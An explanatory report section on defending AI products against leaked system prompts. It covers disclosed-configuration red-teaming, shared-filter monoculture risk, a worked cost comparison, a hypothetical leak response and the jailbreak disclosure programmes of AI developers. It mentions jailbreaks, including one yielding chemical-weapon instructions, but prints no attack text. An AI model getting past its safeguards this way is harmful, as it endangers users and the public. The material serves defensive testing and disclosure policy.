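Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. Their paper recommends the company's tools by name and advises keeping sensitive AI systems away from the public until such tools have checked them. The failures of the model-based defences fit what other teams have found. The filter's perfect score needs to be reproduced independently, preferably with a judge that recognises paraphrases.

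### Testing with the configuration disclosed

Deep and colleagues' attacker had to work out each defence from the assistant's replies. To learn whether its product relies on secrecy, a company needs two teams of testers. The first gets the prompt, the filter's policy, the thresholds and the routing rules, plus a copy of the filter if its weights are open, but no passwords or other real keys. The second gets none of this and serves as a comparison.

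Testers who know the configuration can find faults that a blind test may miss. Someone who knew that Deep and colleagues' filter looked only for exact text would have immediately tried to extract a secret in another form. They would also have seen that the scoring couldn't detect such a leak.

By the same 3/*n* rule, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time, and more against an attacker who improves. Giving testers the configuration adds a small risk, since any of them could leak it, but a leak would do little harm if the product passes.

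### Different defences for different products

A filter will still make mistakes after all this, and products that share it will make the same ones. Security specialists made a similar argument about Windows two decades ago. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk, because a single attack could disrupt so many computers at once. "The goal must be to break the monoculture," they wrote (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) compared this to farming, where a field with a single crop needs ever more fertiliser and pesticide to survive.

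AI products may have the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to all of them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly warns that one bad setting in AI systems that defend others could expose many targets. It suggests that instructing AI systems to vary what they do might be enough to reduce the problem.

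Variety may offer less protection than hoped. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running on 23 models, write 48 versions of the same program in three languages. Variety helped, but the versions still shared many failures, far more than they would have if they had failed independently.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, offer a way to measure how much variety a group of models really has. They look for the smallest number *k* of different attacks that together defeat a chosen share of *M* models, and divide:

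$$\text{SAR} = \frac{k}{M}.$$

A group of assistants can be scored by dividing the number of different attacks needed to defeat a given share of them by the size of the group. If an attacker wants to defeat four out of five assistants, the score is 0.2 when one attack works on all four and 0.8 when each needs its own. Researchers trained 20 varied image classifiers on labels from a common "teacher" model and found that fewer attacks were then enough to defeat 85% of them. Each classifier was still about as hard to defeat by itself as before, so testing them one at a time would have missed the change. Groups of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or a Claude Opus model also scored lower than the groups they came from. When a company trains a small model on a flagship model's outputs, the two may therefore share weaknesses even if their prompts and filters differ.

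### One good defence or several poor ones

A company with a fixed budget has less to spend on each filter if it builds several different ones. Suppose one well-tested filter protects three products, and an attacker has a 2% chance of defeating it in a given month (all numbers are invented). For the same money, the company could build three separate filters, each with a 10% chance of failing in that month. Assume for now that they fail independently.

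| | One shared filter | Three separate filters |
|---|---|---|
| At least one product falls | 2% | 27.1% |
| All three fall | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average number that fall | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The separate filters are much better at preventing a total failure but worse in every other respect. Let *L* be the harm when one product falls and *X* the extra harm when all three fall together. The separate filters are the better choice only if

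$$0.30L + 0.001X < 0.06L + 0.02X,$$

which means that *X* has to be more than about 12.6 times *L*. That could be true for a worm that shuts down hospitals, but it's hard to believe for three chatbots that occasionally write something rude. If the filters share some weaknesses, as the experiments suggest they would, all three will fall together more often and the case for separate filters gets weaker still.

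The best-defended product has the most to lose from an even split. In this example its monthly risk rises from 2% to 10%, although protecting it was the original reason for worrying about leaks. The monoculture argument is stronger for a whole economy than for one company's products, because an economy has many more budgets and a simultaneous failure would do far more damage.

Companies can also vary a common design. In March 2006, Microsoft announced that it would add "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista to help it resist viruses and worms, as CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported. Everyone could still use the same well-tested product, but an attack on one copy was less likely to work unchanged on another. An AI company could similarly keep its best filter in every deployment and vary what surrounds it.

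### A company with three products

Imagine a company with a flagship assistant, a small model that answers questions on a help page, and an old integration with a partner's booking site. The company trained the small model on the flagship's outputs. A developer copied the flagship's safety prompt into the integration two years ago, and hardly anyone has looked at it since. All three systems use the same filter.

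The company should keep the policy common, since customers will expect the same answer about medicine doses wherever they ask. It should also keep the common filter if that is the best one it has, as well as the code that checks permissions. The things worth varying are mostly cheap:

| Part | Flagship | Small model | Old integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Full safety rules | Only the rules for help questions | Only the rules for bookings |
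| Filter | Common filter, plus a separate check for the gravest risks | Common filter, own threshold | Common filter, own threshold |
| Credentials | Its own | Its own, with fewer powers | Its own, until the company retires it |

It makes more sense to leave out rules that a product doesn't need than to reword the same policy for each product, which would be mostly wasted effort. A help page that can't run code needs no instructions about running code, and if they are left out, a leak from it can't reveal them. The flagship's separate check gives it a layer of defence that neither of the other products can expose. The company could also put a different harmless random string in each prompt, so that if a copy appears online with the string intact, the company can tell which product leaked.

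The company should retire the old integration. It probably has few users, and it may well be the most likely of the three to leak, which would make it the main source of risk to the others. If a contract with the partner prevents the company from retiring it, the company can trim its prompt and cut its credentials to the minimum until the contract ends.

Now suppose that the old integration leaks its prompt before the company has done any of this. The company should immediately replace any credentials in the text and search all its products for the same rules. Then it should give the leaked text to testers and have them attack every product that uses it. In this invented case the company accepts a success rate of up to 1%:

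| Product | Success rate before the leak | With the leaked text |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Small model | 0.8% | 3% |
| Old integration | 8% | 12% |

The flagship needs no emergency change. The small model's defence depended on secrecy, so the model needs a stronger one. The old integration was too weak even before the leak, and the company should shut it down straight away. Without the tests, the company might have spent its first week rewriting the flagship's prompt.

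The company should repeat the tests on each model after any fix. A fix that works on the flagship may do little for the small model, as Das and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 and Gemma 2 suggest. The testers should also include harmless requests to check whether the fix has started to block ordinary customers.

### Warning other companies

A company can search its own products for a leaked rule or a shared weakness, but not a competitor's. Outside researchers often find attacks that work on several companies' models, but they may not be free to tell every company affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this problem from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) as an independent researcher, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

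In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and required participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement barred participants from disclosing flaws without the company's consent, even flaws it had already fixed, and OpenAI's covered all findings and communications. A researcher who reported a jailbreak to one company therefore couldn't be sure they were allowed to warn another whose model had the same weakness.

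Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI offered researchers even less, excluding jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Confidentiality matters because a criminal could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. But privately warning another affected developer carries much less of that risk. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay, but it is open to anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement.

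Barton-Cooper and Gleave want other companies to write similar exceptions into their agreements and to publish the standards they use to grade reports. Yang and colleagues' experience shows why common standards might help. All six platforms acknowledged their reports of leaked prompts, but only Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem's severity.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would then have a limited period to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. The clearing house would also pay bounties, funded by the developers, and publish how quickly each company fixes its models.

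The CERT Coordination Center has accepted reports of flaws in ordinary software and arranged fixes among the affected companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though it depends on developers choosing to respond. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also has an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

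A clearing house would hold working attacks on the most capable models, which would make it an attractive target, and the slowest developer could delay publication for everyone. It would also have to know whom to warn. It could test a jailbreak on each major model, but for a leaked filter policy it would need to know which products use that filter, and companies that buy their guardrails from a vendor rarely say so. The vendor has a list of its customers, so it may be the only one able to warn them all.
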